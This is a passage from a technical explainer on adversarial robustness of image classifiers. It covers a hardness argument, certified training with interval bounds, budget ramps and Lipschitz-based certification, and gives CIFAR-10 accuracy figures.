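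The proof has a gap because it covers only perturbations that land exactly on another data point. An attacker who can also move points into the space between them can make any two identical. Doubling all the distances closes the gap. Two points then conflict only if an edge joins them, and the task becomes finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, which is also NP-hard.

This worst-case result gives strong reason to doubt that any efficient schedule can find the most robust classifier for every dataset, but ordinary images may be much easier than the graphs in the proof.

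### Certified training

Certified training offers a guarantee only for a radius chosen in advance. It produces networks for which software, called a verifier, can prove that no perturbation within that radius changes the answer for a given input. The verifier looks for the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class within the radius. If all these leads are positive, the input is certified.

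Ordinary adversarial training rarely produces networks that a verifier can handle. De Palma compared adversarially trained networks with certified networks of the same architecture in 2026. The certified accuracies cover the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Radius and training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255, certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
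| 8/255, adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255, certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The largest perturbation budget that keeps clean accuracy acceptable is considerably smaller with certified training than with adversarial training. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 reduced clean accuracy by 26 points with certified training, compared with 10 points with adversarial training.

Searching over the radius for a trained network is more reliable than searching over training budgets. A proof at 4/255 also covers 2/255, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Bisection can therefore estimate the largest radius at which the network is robust on a given image, until the verifier runs out of time (De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image). But this only measures the trained network's robustness, so it doesn't show whether another training budget would have worked better.

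#### Why the bounds need a ramp

Many certified methods train on interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could take. If every input to a unit can vary by r in either direction, the unit's weighted sum can vary by r times the sum of its absolute weights. The calculation then repeats for the next layer.

These ranges can grow quickly. If the absolute weights into each unit add up to 3 and ReLU units don't narrow the ranges, the range after seven layers is 3⁷ = 2,187 times the budget. A budget of 8/255 then allows each class score to vary by about 69 in either direction, while a budget of 0.1/255 allows less than 1.

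The bounds are also looser than the true range. If two units copy the same input and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent, so it gives a range from −2ε to 2ε.

With such wide ranges, an untrained network can lower its loss most easily by shrinking its weights, which also removes the differences between classes. A ramp lets it learn to separate the classes while the ranges are narrow, then keep the ranges narrow as the budget grows. Wu and Vorobeychik likewise note that interval bounds are meaningful only at small budgets. In BankHeist, an agent trained on bounds scored 228.5 at 15/255, and 961.5 after further training on actual attacks at the largest budgets.

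In 2026, De Palma raised the perturbation budget over 80 epochs on CIFAR-10. Interval bounds are loose, but De Palma reports that they work better for training than most tighter bounds because the resulting loss is smoother.

Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, certify a vision model by limiting its Lipschitz constant L, the most its outputs can change per unit of change in the input. An ℓ2 perturbation of length r can shrink the gap between two class scores by at most √2·L·r. With L = 1, a gap of 0.2 therefore certifies a radius of about 0.141, or 36/255, the radius they chose. Their loss varies the radius during training to balance clean and certified accuracy. Without extra training images, the model reached 71.8% clean accuracy and 63.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.
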